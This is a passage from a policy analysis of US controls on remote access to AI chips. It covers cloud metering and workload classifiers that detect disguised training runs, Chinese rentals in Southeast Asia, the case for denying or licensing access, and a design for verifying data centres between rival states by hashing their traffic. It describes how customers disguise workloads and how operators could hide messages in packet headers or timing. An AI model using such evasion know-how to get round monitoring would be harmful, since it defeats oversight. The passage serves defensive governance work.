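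*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends recording the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer can divide a training run among several providers and use them in turn. Someone who rents 20,000 H100s for four days uses fewer than 2 million chip-hours, well under the 7 million in the example. But very few customers need 20,000 chips at once, so an order of that size is a good reason to ask what the chips are for.

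Ansari considers monitoring through billing records deployable today, but points out that a provider's records do not cover a customer's own machines or what it rents elsewhere. Heim and Egan suggest that providers use a method called private set intersection to compare their lists of customers approaching the threshold. Each provider scrambles its list with a secret key, and the calculation reveals only the names that appear on both lists. This would ease the privacy problem and some of the worry about antitrust law, which can restrict what competitors tell one another. Heim and Egan also propose that providers report to the Commerce Department every six months on how much compute each region is buying, so that officials would notice a sudden rise in small orders.

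Such a comparison misses a customer that uses different names at the two providers, unless both providers have traced those names to the same owner. For example, a customer could rent 600 chips from one provider through a firm in Singapore and 600 from the other through a firm in Dubai. Accurate metering therefore does little to stop this kind of evasion without good identity checks.

### What the machines are doing

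Providers can learn something about a customer's work without reading its data, because training produces a recognisable pattern of chip activity. In each cycle, the chips run the model forwards on a batch of examples and then backwards to calculate how to adjust it. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. The chips in a large run constantly exchange results with one another but exchange little data with the outside world. Inference has no backward step, and when it serves the public, its load rises and falls with the number of users.

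Providers can also learn about a customer's work from the layout of the machines. A customer who orders tens of thousands of chips joined by very fast links probably intends to train a large model. Six commercial providers interviewed for *Governing Through the Cloud* between October 2023 and February 2024 indicated that companies like theirs often already collect data on chip use and network traffic to keep their services running well.

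Software can learn to classify workloads from this data. In an early test, classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT reached 95% accuracy in identifying which of ten model designs an AI workload used. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that this accuracy may not carry over to a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguised their work.

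Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

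They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to see through them. When they tested it on a type of disguise it had not been trained on, it was right 92% of the time on average, across 20 types. On the hardest workloads, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. Accuracy was at least 99.6% for all the runs that used several GPUs, which is encouraging because serious training needs many chips. But no machine in the test had more than eight GPUs, and the average run used about five minutes of GPU time. A frontier training run uses thousands of times as many chips for weeks.

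False alarms matter more when training is rare. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs. At the published error rates, the classifier would find all or nearly all of the 10 and wrongly flag about 30 others, so about three in four alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari note that a user can adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms, though it would then miss more training. A provider could also apply it only to customers with hundreds of chips, among whom training is common, and ask the customer about an alarm before reporting anyone.

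Another test, reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), measured electric current with a probe instead of relying on the chip's own readings. It used 930 five-second recordings from a single H200 running 17 language models and 25 other programs. The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The test also included 680 recordings of work disguised in four ways, and a hardened version of the classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of them. The probe is more useful to an outside inspector who does not trust the operator than to a cloud provider, which controls the machine and whose customers cannot easily falsify the chip's readings.

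A provider can also ask customers to declare their work and then look for anything that doesn't fit. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to a single GPU, using reference recordings of the declared work made separately on the same chip. The detector doesn't need examples of forbidden training, so in principle it should still work against a new disguise. However, someone has to make the reference recordings, and they would keep going out of date if a customer changed its software every day.

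Evidence at the scale of a whole data centre is much weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method for detecting one dominant training run from the rhythm of a site's total power draw, but only on artificial recordings, because no real ones were available. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference, but the measurements were made for energy planning, not for detecting concealed workloads. There is no public evidence that a classifier has ever detected disguised training by a paying customer on a commercial cloud.

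Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not show what a model is for, which is the main question for arms control. Training a model to find tanks in aerial photographs looks much the same from outside as training one to find tractors, because the arithmetic is the same and only the pictures differ. A provider may be able to infer the purpose from what it knows about the customer's identity or business, but not from power measurements. The classifier also would not help a provider apply the November rule's exception for recommender systems, because it does not distinguish a model that ranks videos from one that writes software.

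### Encryption of data in use

Providers have long encrypted data in storage and in transit. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the host machine could in principle read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the customer's code and data in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the provider's own software cannot read. Before sending anything secret, the customer gets a signed statement from the chip of what software is running and checks that it is the right software. The H100 supports confidential computing, and providers increasingly offer it.

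Encryption of this kind hides the program, the data and the model's weights, but the provider can still see how many chips the customer has, how long it uses them, how much electricity they draw and how much traffic leaves the building. Nvidia's version turns off the chip's detailed performance counters because they could leak information about the data, so the provider loses some of its more precise measurements. Coarser measurements such as power are harder to hide, because the chip has to draw current to do the work.

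Few providers would read their customers' data even if it were unencrypted. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that providers do so only with permission, under legal compulsion, or when they need to keep the machines working. Confidential computing mainly prevents them from reading the data later, for instance under a court order.

The same technology might also let a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. The chip could sign a statement that the customer ran a particular safety test on its model, or that it did not use a particular dataset in training. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautioned that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. Proving that a model has no military purpose would be harder, because a program would first need a definition of military data that it could apply to millions of photographs.

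### A sold chip and a rented chip

Heim and Egan argue that a government can control rented compute more precisely than it can control chips. The table follows their comparison, adjusted for the classifier results and for what a customer can keep after losing access.

| | Sold chip | Rented chip |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the user | The seller checks the buyer before the sale and rarely learns of later transfers | The provider can repeat its checks for as long as the contract lasts |
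| Measuring use | The seller has no record | The provider meters every hour |
| Learning the purpose | The seller depends on the buyer's word or a later inspection | The provider can often recognise training but cannot tell military from civilian work |
| Stopping use | The seller can refuse further sales and support but cannot recall the chip | The provider can end access at once, though the customer keeps any model it has downloaded |
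| Passing it on | The buyer can resell or smuggle the chip | The customer can resell access |

The comparison favours renting, but it leaves out that somebody had to buy every rented chip. To the United States, the machines in the Malaysian data centre are exports, and a cloud provider in Singapore holds most of the powers in the right-hand column. The United States benefits from those powers only if the provider is willing to use them or the law can compel it to. If the provider is a foreign company that already has all the chips it needs, the United States has little more control over those chips than over chips sold outright.

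### Conditions on a foreign data centre

One way to gain influence over a foreign provider is to set conditions before it gets the chips. The best-known example is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had close business ties with China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, under an agreement that gave binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 accepted security restrictions on the AI technology it would receive, and reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

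G42's case shows that a foreign operator will accept substantial conditions if it wants the chips badly enough. It is harder to tell how well those conditions work, because neither the full terms nor any record of compliance is public. The US government also had unusual leverage, since G42 planned to keep expanding and needed American approval for each new shipment.

The United States had meanwhile tried to make such bargains routine. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a status for foreign data centres that American officials had approved in advance. Operators that qualified, which BIS called "trusted end users", could receive advanced chips and nearly everything else they needed for a data centre without a separate licence for each shipment. Unlike a one-off licence, the status gives the operator a continuing privilege to lose. A government that finds a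 barred customer using the machines can withdraw the status and stop further shipments.

### Objections from customers and providers

Customers may reasonably object that they rent machines expecting nobody to watch what they do. Egan and Heim acknowledge that requirements with a significant effect on privacy would provoke a backlash from the industry, and cite Apple's resistance in 2016 to the FBI's demand for help unlocking a phone. They reply that their scheme would use only records that providers already keep and would affect very few customers. That is a good answer for chip-hours but a less convincing one for identity checks, which would collect home addresses, birth dates and nationalities. One of their possible warning signs is a director or senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern. That would flag many academics with no military connection,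 so it should prompt a closer look rather than a refusal.

Trade secrets are at risk even if nobody reads the customer's code. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the readings contain no data or weights, but also cite a 2022 study in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. The largest cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so a customer may be renting from a competitor. Providers could reduce the risk by taking readings only once a second, deleting them soon afterwards and passing on only the classifier's result. Customers would still have to trust the provider with the raw measurements, though they already do so whenever they rent a machine.

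Banks' experience suggests that compliance can be very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less, because it would cover a few large customers and providers with large legal staffs. This was plausible for a threshold at the level of GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. The November rule covers a much smaller amount of compute, and if it counts all of a provider's Chinese customers together, the provider must also establish who owns the small ones. The cost per customer would still be modest compared with the price of the chips, but a small provider has fewer large contracts to spread it over.

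The most serious problem is that providers have an incentive not to look closely at their customers, since they lose revenue if they find a reason to turn one away. Banks had the same incentive. For more than a decade after the United States introduced reporting duties in the 1970s, regulators did not enforce them and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also began splitting large cash payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

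Penalties should work reasonably well on the big American providers, which have far more to lose than one customer's revenue. They will work less well on a small foreign operator that depends on a single Chinese client. Egan and Heim mention that in December 2022 Congress increased the rewards for reporting money laundering. A similar reward might help more here than another questionnaire, because the engineers who create the accounts and answer the support calls often know who is using the machines.

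## Whether to deny rivals remote access

Customer checks can show who is renting a chip, but a government still has to decide whom to turn away. For the United States, this decision mainly concerns China, because Chinese companies have rented American chips abroad for years, nearly always legally. The November 2026 rule required a licence for most of these rentals but left open how many officials should grant.

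### What Chinese companies rent

Most of the known tenants are commercial companies. Tan identifies the Shanghai start-up with about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia as INF Tech, which used them to train models for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

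The Tencent deal is a better guide than INF Tech's to what a large company can get. At 40% of peak speed, 15,000 B200s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 86 days. The fleet is 45 times the November threshold.

Tencent has since arranged access to another 6,000 chips, Nvidia GB300s in Indonesia, through Nscale, a British cloud company with about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi model on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the growing risks of renting compute in Southeast Asia, says many people in the industry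 think this accusation led the Bureau of Industry and Security to start checking data centres there.

The evidence on the Chinese state is thinner. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked bodies that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. The count shows demand but not whether these bodies got access, and "state-linked" can describe a university as well as an army institute.

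It is hard to say what share of China's AI computing happens abroad. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* analysis which found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Wallstreetcn reports that in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, customers had contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, up from under 0.4 at the end of 2023. If a third of that served Chinese companies, that would be about 0.8 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all data centres in China at just over 24 gigawatts, so Johor would add about 3%.

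The offshore share looks small when measured in electricity. It is probably much larger for AI training, since many data centres in China run ordinary servers, while those in Johor can hold chips that nobody may legally sell to China. People in the industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing, in an article carried by Wallstreetcn, that many Chinese AI companies now "train abroad, infer at home".

Chinese companies also own chips abroad. One industry source quoted by GMA Network estimated that exporters shipped these companies hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in the year before the May 2026 guidance, when the headquarters requirement was in doubt. The rental deals with INF Tech and Tencent cover about 23,000 chips. If the estimate is even roughly right, ownership abroad matters more than the best-known rentals.

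### The case for denial

The argument for denial has four premises:

1. The United States restricts AI chips because of the computation they do.
2. A rented chip does the same computation as a bought one.
3. Nobody can reliably separate a Chinese company's civilian work from its military work.
4. Without rented chips, China would be slower to develop AI with military uses.

If all four are true, restricting sales while allowing rentals makes little sense.

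The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its rule as bringing remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments. But American policy on shipments is mixed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Since January 2026, however, officials have been willing to consider sales to China of the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell but does the same kind of work. Consistency would mean letting Chinese companies rent H200s on the terms on which they can buy them and refusing to sell or rent them Blackwells, so it doesn't support a ban on all rentals.

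A rented chip does the same work as an owned one for training, but not for jobs that are too secret for a foreign host or have to run in combat. Renting has even been the better option for Chinese companies. Tencent could rent B200s through a Japanese provider when it could not legally buy them, and a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200.

The claim about civilian and military work is also fairly strong. A provider cannot tell from power readings or billing records whether a model is for military or civilian use, and the customer's name may not settle it either. Faisal writes that Alibaba helped to set up an AI laboratory with ties to China's armed forces, whose researchers have studied how to automate cyberattacks and simulate war games. Alibaba also runs one of the world's largest online shopping businesses, so a rule that gives it access as a retailer would also give access to the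 laboratory's partner, because they are the same company.

Chinese developers also publish many of their best models, including, according to Everlyn and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Chinese army can download such a model whether or not its developer has military ties, so checking customers for those ties would not help. But the same argument also applies to American open models, which the Chinese army and every other army can download too.

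It is easier to judge a missile institute on the US blacklist, which is plainly a military customer, or INF Tech, whose financial models are plainly of little military interest. The premise is therefore a stronger reason to refuse companies like Alibaba than to refuse every customer with a head office in China.

### How much delay denial could buy

Whether denial would slow China depends on what its developers could use instead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) examined the main domestic alternative and estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips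 are less energy-efficient.

The gap looks smaller in national totals. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at 15–20% of American investment and projects that Chinese spending will double in 2026, to about $139 billion. China's data centres of every kind have 43% of the electrical capacity of America's, according to Everlyn and colleagues' figures. China seems to have enough buildings and electricity but too few good chips, which are what its companies rent abroad.

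A simple model gives a sense of the delay. Suppose a developer gets a fraction *s* of its training compute from foreign rentals and loses all of it at once. It can still reach the same result later, when better methods and more domestic chips have made up the loss. If together they multiply its effective compute by *g* each year, then

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln *g*.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress gives *g* = 6. If the developer's domestic compute also doubles every year, *g* = 12.

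| Share of training compute rented abroad | Delay from better methods alone (*g* = 6) | Delay if domestic compute also doubles yearly (*g* = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1½ months | 1 month |
| 50% | 4½ months | 3½ months |
| 75% | 9 months | 6½ months |
| 90% | 15 months | 11 months |

The true delay could be longer than the model estimates, because developers find better methods by running experiments, and one that loses its chips will also improve its methods more slowly. The delay could also be shorter, because the developer could move domestic chips from serving users to training, buy H200s under licence, or rent chips in Virginia, which the November rule probably does not cover.

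Denying access therefore probably delays rivals by months, or by about a year for a company that trains almost entirely abroad. The delay might be valuable if it comes just as a model learns to find software flaws and defenders need time to fix them. It would matter much less to a weapons programme that takes ten years.

### Leverage, retaliation and substitutes

The main objection on timing is that the United States can cut off access only once. Tan presents cloud controls as a tool that Washington could hold in reserve and use quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening. A sudden cutoff in a crisis would interrupt Chinese developers' training runs, whereas the November rule gave existing services 90 days to obtain a licence. That is slightly longer than Tencent's 15,000 B200s would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

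Supporters of denial can reply that American leverage was already weakening. Beijing has been pushing its technology companies towards domestic chips and, according to Tan, was unenthusiastic about the offer of H200s. If Chinese developers will need American chips less every year, a threat saved for 2029 may achieve very little. Blocking rentals also makes licensed sales more valuable, because a company that can rent a B200 has little reason to bargain over an H200. These are good replies, but they depend on how fast Huawei's output grows, and Epoch's evidence suggests that American leverage will last a few more years.

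Retaliation is a more immediate danger. In 2025 the United States extended export controls to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. Partly in response, and partly because of American tariffs, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American arms manufacturers need, so a policy meant to weaken China's armed forces could delay American weapons. According to the law firm Pillsbury, China kept the legal framework for its controls and could reinstate them. Its ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force during the suspension.

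The day after the November rule was released, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but did not specify any. China had reason to wait, since its leader, Xi Jinping, was about to meet President Trump for the third time that year.

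The threat has probably already affected American policy. Tang reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the Singapore reseller Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Supporters of denial could fairly say that giving in to such threats lets Beijing veto American export controls. But that argument applies to any control China dislikes, so it doesn't show that denying remote access does more good than harm.

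CCPIT's *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026) reports that Chinese experts also object to the guidance issued in May 2026 on the grounds that restrictions hurt American companies and speed up Chinese technology. The rental rule is likely to have little effect at first. Tencent's Japanese deal and all of Nscale's Chinese leases come to about $4.2 billion over several years, or 3% of what Rhodium expects China to spend on AI in 2026 alone. Spending that money in China instead would not give Huawei many more chips, because its sales are limited by how many it can make. The larger effect may be on engineers, because if Chinese developers can no longer train on Nvidia chips, they will have to make their training software work well on Huawei's, which would help later Chinese models.

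Nvidia opposes denial, arguing that broad access to American computing keeps foreign developers in the American ecosystem. This is partly right, because rewriting software for another chip takes a lot of work. But "train abroad, infer at home" already lets Chinese companies use American chips where they help most and Chinese chips for much of the rest, so renting may only delay the switch to Huawei.

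Customers in other countries could also leave American suppliers. Checks on end users cost providers money, and Tan warns that foreign data centres might buy Chinese chips to avoid these checks. Alibaba is an obvious alternative supplier. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* that Alibaba plans to open its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and to add capacity in Malaysia, Germany, France and the United Arab Emirates.

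For AI training, this is not yet much of a threat. Alibaba is headquartered in China, so it needs a US licence to put advanced Nvidia chips in any of those places, and Chinese suppliers have few AI chips of their own to export. The danger is greater for ordinary cloud services, which can run on less advanced hardware. A Malaysian bank that wanted to avoid American paperwork could switch to Alibaba without noticing much difference.

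### What the United States learns by hosting a rival

Open access could also benefit American intelligence. If a Chinese developer rents from an American provider, US agencies may be able to obtain records about it under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. They could learn how many chips it uses and when a big training run starts, and perhaps something about its methods. If the developer moves to a data centre in China, the agencies have to rely on satellites, spies and the company's own announcements.

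This argument is weaker for renting in Indonesia than for renting in Virginia. The providers in the largest known deals are Japanese and British, so the United States may have learned less from these rentals than their size suggests. A developer that expects surveillance will also keep its most sensitive work elsewhere, so agencies would see the commercial work of a company like Tencent much more clearly than anything it does for the army.

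Even a partial view could stop American officials from greatly overestimating a rival's progress, and it might give them several weeks' warning of an unusually large run. Only the intelligence agencies know how often it has done either. Tan recommends that Congress find out before it closes the channel, which seems sensible.

The November rule may accidentally improve American intelligence if Chinese companies that lose access in Malaysia move to data centres in the United States. But they would still have the computing power, so anyone who supported the rule in order to slow China would regard this as a failure.

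### What the host countries want

The host countries have a lot to lose. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market and that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the sector, fell by as much as 19% the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes's *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

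Malaysia has mostly gone along with the United States. Four days before the announcement, its trade minister was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 18 November he told operators to comply with the American rule, but wanted Washington to explain how it applied to services for third parties. He said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules.

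Malaysia's government then prepared to advise data centre operators not to house or serve seven firms blacklisted by the United States, as Tan Ai Leng (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The seven companies include Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which had reportedly run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on 1 December. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking mostly about chips made in Malaysia, so it is unclear how far he would apply this to rented chips. But the November rule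 depends on the customer's nationality, and he plainly does not want to choose investors on that basis.

Singapore offered more practical help. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that it does not enforce other countries' export controls but could arrange for American officials to check how companies there use their chips. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) adds that the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore. The country can be flexible about transit trade because, although it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's sales revenue in 2025, only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong was more worried about the chips used in Singapore than about those passing through.

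Neither government has much reason to share all of Washington's aims. Supporters of denial want to keep chips from China's army, but Tan reports that they also want to protect American AI companies from Chinese competition. Malaysia might accept some lost business to avoid helping a missile programme, but it has no reason to do so to protect OpenAI's market share. The United States lacks its own inspectors and police in host countries, and it should expect less help from those governments the more the rule looks like industrial policy.

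Before the rule came out, Nvidia reportedly told cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That would cap the share of a provider's revenue that comes from Chinese customers, but not how much it rents to them. A company with $2 billion in revenue could still earn $980 million from Chinese customers, which is most of the value of Tencent's Japanese deal.

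Existing contracts are the hardest problem for cloud companies. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. If a provider with such a contract has no licence by 17 February 2027, it will have to choose between keeping its tenant and getting more chips. Industry groups had already objected to the Remote Access Security Act.

### Licensed, monitored and revocable access

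The United States could take a middle course between a ban and an open market by letting some Chinese companies rent chips under licences that it can withdraw. Each licence would name the customer, the data centre and the number of chips. The provider would meter the work and report on it, and officials could refuse licences to blacklisted companies, military institutes and any applicant that would not disclose its owners.

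The best argument for managed access is that denial gains little more than a few months, while managed access lets American companies keep selling chips and lets officials learn who is training large models and when. Host countries also keep most of their business, and Beijing has less reason to retaliate than it would against a ban. Cutting off all access can serve as leverage only once. Managed access largely solves this problem because officials can withdraw one licence as a warning and leave the others in force.

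It also needs no new law for data centres abroad, since the November rule already provides for case-by-case review. Tan suggests a narrow version in which providers apply strict checks to blacklisted companies and their affiliates, audits begin above a compute threshold, and officials examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. That would exclude most small customers and limit the number of cases, which matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles to enforce its hardware controls.

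The plan depends on officials acting quickly, and the Megaspeed case is not encouraging. Tang reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 the department's agents carried out on-site checks and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the government did not blacklist the company until November 2026, about 17 months later. In that time, 15,000 B200s could complete six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a licence that took as long to revoke would differ little from a permanent one.

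Short licences would help. If a licence lapsed every 60 days unless officials renewed it, a department that hesitated would end access instead of letting the customer continue, as it would under a permanent licence. Tencent's fleet would need 86 days for the large run, so officials would have to review the customer at least once before the run finished. Tenants would dislike this, and some would refuse to sign a five-year lease on such terms, but those that stayed would have a strong reason to answer questions.

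Managed access suits companies such as INF Tech, which have modest needs and no known military ties. The case for refusing Blackwell chips is much stronger for a company like Alibaba, because metering cannot show which of its models the laboratory's researchers later use. If the Bureau cannot make renewals depend on a real review, denial is the safer policy for every large Chinese developer, because managed access would then add paperwork but in practice leave access open.

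### What would change the argument

Licensing decisions after 17 February 2027 will show which policy the United States has chosen. The rule is a form of managed access if the Bureau approves most applications with reporting conditions, but a ban if it refuses nearly all of them or takes so long that customers give up. Outsiders will be able to tell which only if the Bureau publishes its licensing figures.

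Supporters of denial should expect Chinese developers to fall further behind during 2027. Under the model above, a company that rented half its training compute should slip by about four months. A wider gap would be good evidence that denial works if Chinese developers themselves blamed a shortage of chips, but weak evidence if American developers had simply sped up. Proof that a Chinese military unit had trained a useful model on rented foreign chips would also considerably strengthen the case for denial, since the tenants in the public record are still mostly commercial.

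The case for denying access would be weaker if a leading Chinese model were trained entirely on Huawei chips, especially if Huawei could supply tens of thousands more of them to other developers. It would also be weaker if many Chinese customers began renting in Virginia, because the rule would then have moved the computing without reducing it. If China restores its rare-earth controls and Washington responds by quietly granting licences, the United States will have suffered the retaliation while China still gets the computing.

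The argument for managed access would be much stronger if officials caught a licensed tenant misusing its chips and cut it off within weeks. Another case like Megaspeed would seriously weaken it. Malaysia's proposed monitoring law also matters, because local inspectors could visit a data centre in Johor far more often than American ones could, though this would help only if Malaysia wants them to find violations.

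## How states could verify what data centres are used for

Malaysia could send inspectors into a data centre in Johor because it is on Malaysian territory. The United States and China have no such power over each other's data centres. If they agreed to limit what those data centres do, each would have to rely on what the other let it see and what it could learn from outside.

### Why a rival is harder to check than a customer

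A cloud provider can monitor a customer using its own machines, meters and engineers, but in a check between states the suspect is the data centre's operator, which controls all three. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) starts from the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to hide a breach. The state doing the checking, usually called the verifier, may itself want to steal models, code and customer data, so the operator has good reason to keep the verifier's equipment out of the building.

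Nobody knows how to make a chip that both sides would trust, though supplying one would solve much of this problem. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can build a fault into a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya's overview, specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

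The verifier does have one advantage, which is that a state that cheats on an agreement normally wants to look as if it is keeping it. It has to stay hidden every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. Cheating doesn't pay when

probability of detection × cost of detection > gain from cheating.

If being caught would harm a government ten times as much as cheating would benefit it, a chance of detection above 10% should be enough to deter it. But this works only if the verifier can tell cheating from accidents. A cosmic ray can cause a mismatch by flipping a bit in a computer's memory, and if a state treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

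### Known data centres and hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into four questions. Three concern data centres the verifier knows about: whether the operator described its work truthfully, whether that work obeys the rules, and whether the operator left anything out. The fourth is whether the state has hidden data centres or a large, scattered collection of chips. The paper considers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes nearly all universities and ordinary businesses.

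A verifier can attach instruments in a known data centre and ask for records, but must first find a hidden one from outside, probably against the wishes of the government concerned. If hidden sites are easy to build, verifying the known ones achieves little, because a cheat will do the forbidden work at a hidden site.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for verifying how known data centres are used. Hidden work is of little use unless its results leave the building, so the design would record all traffic in and out and require the operator to account for it later.

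The verifier never sees the traffic itself. It keeps hashes, which are short numbers that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The operator therefore can't substitute other data afterwards. The process has seven steps:

1. Guards and sensors make sure that the chips have no connection to the outside world except through a gateway device.
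2. The data centre decrypts incoming traffic before it reaches the gateway, so the gateway normally handles readable data.
3. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers to which both sides have contributed. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between them could carry a message too.
4. A processor supplied by the verifier computes a hash for each group of packets and sends it out over optical fibre. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal, and the operator computes the same hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
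5. The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
6. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator puts the matching data, with a description of the work, into a closed computing facility that both sides watch.
7. Computers in the facility run the declared work again and check whether the result gives the same hash.

Suppose the gateway computes one hash for every 150 packets, and the data centre sends each token of an answer in its own packet. Two customers receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier asks about that hash, the operator has to supply both customers' prompts, and the facility has to reproduce all 150 packets exactly.

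In Cankaya's overview, the operator fails the check if the data is missing or does not match its hash. If the data matches but the declared work does not reproduce it, the two sides investigate, because the operator may have lied or recorded the wrong software version, or a machine may have malfunctioned. The overview leaves open how they would investigate, which is partly a political question.

The closed facility needs protection against sabotage of its own hardware. Cankaya proposes at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, which release a verdict only if they agree. Each group has a fast AI chip that nobody needs to trust and a small, simple computer that sends the chip its inputs but withholds the answer the operator claimed. A sabotaged chip therefore can't produce a matching answer without doing the calculation.

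If enough checks confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that work also accounts for most of the machines' time, leaving few chip-hours for anything else.

### What exists and what it would cost

Nobody has built the gateway, so the combined design is unproven, although its parts are fairly well proven. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits a second, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, but they built them for owners who trusted the devices.

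All the cost figures are estimates. Cankaya and colleagues considered a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and 200 bytes of data for each token sent. In a year the operator would have to store

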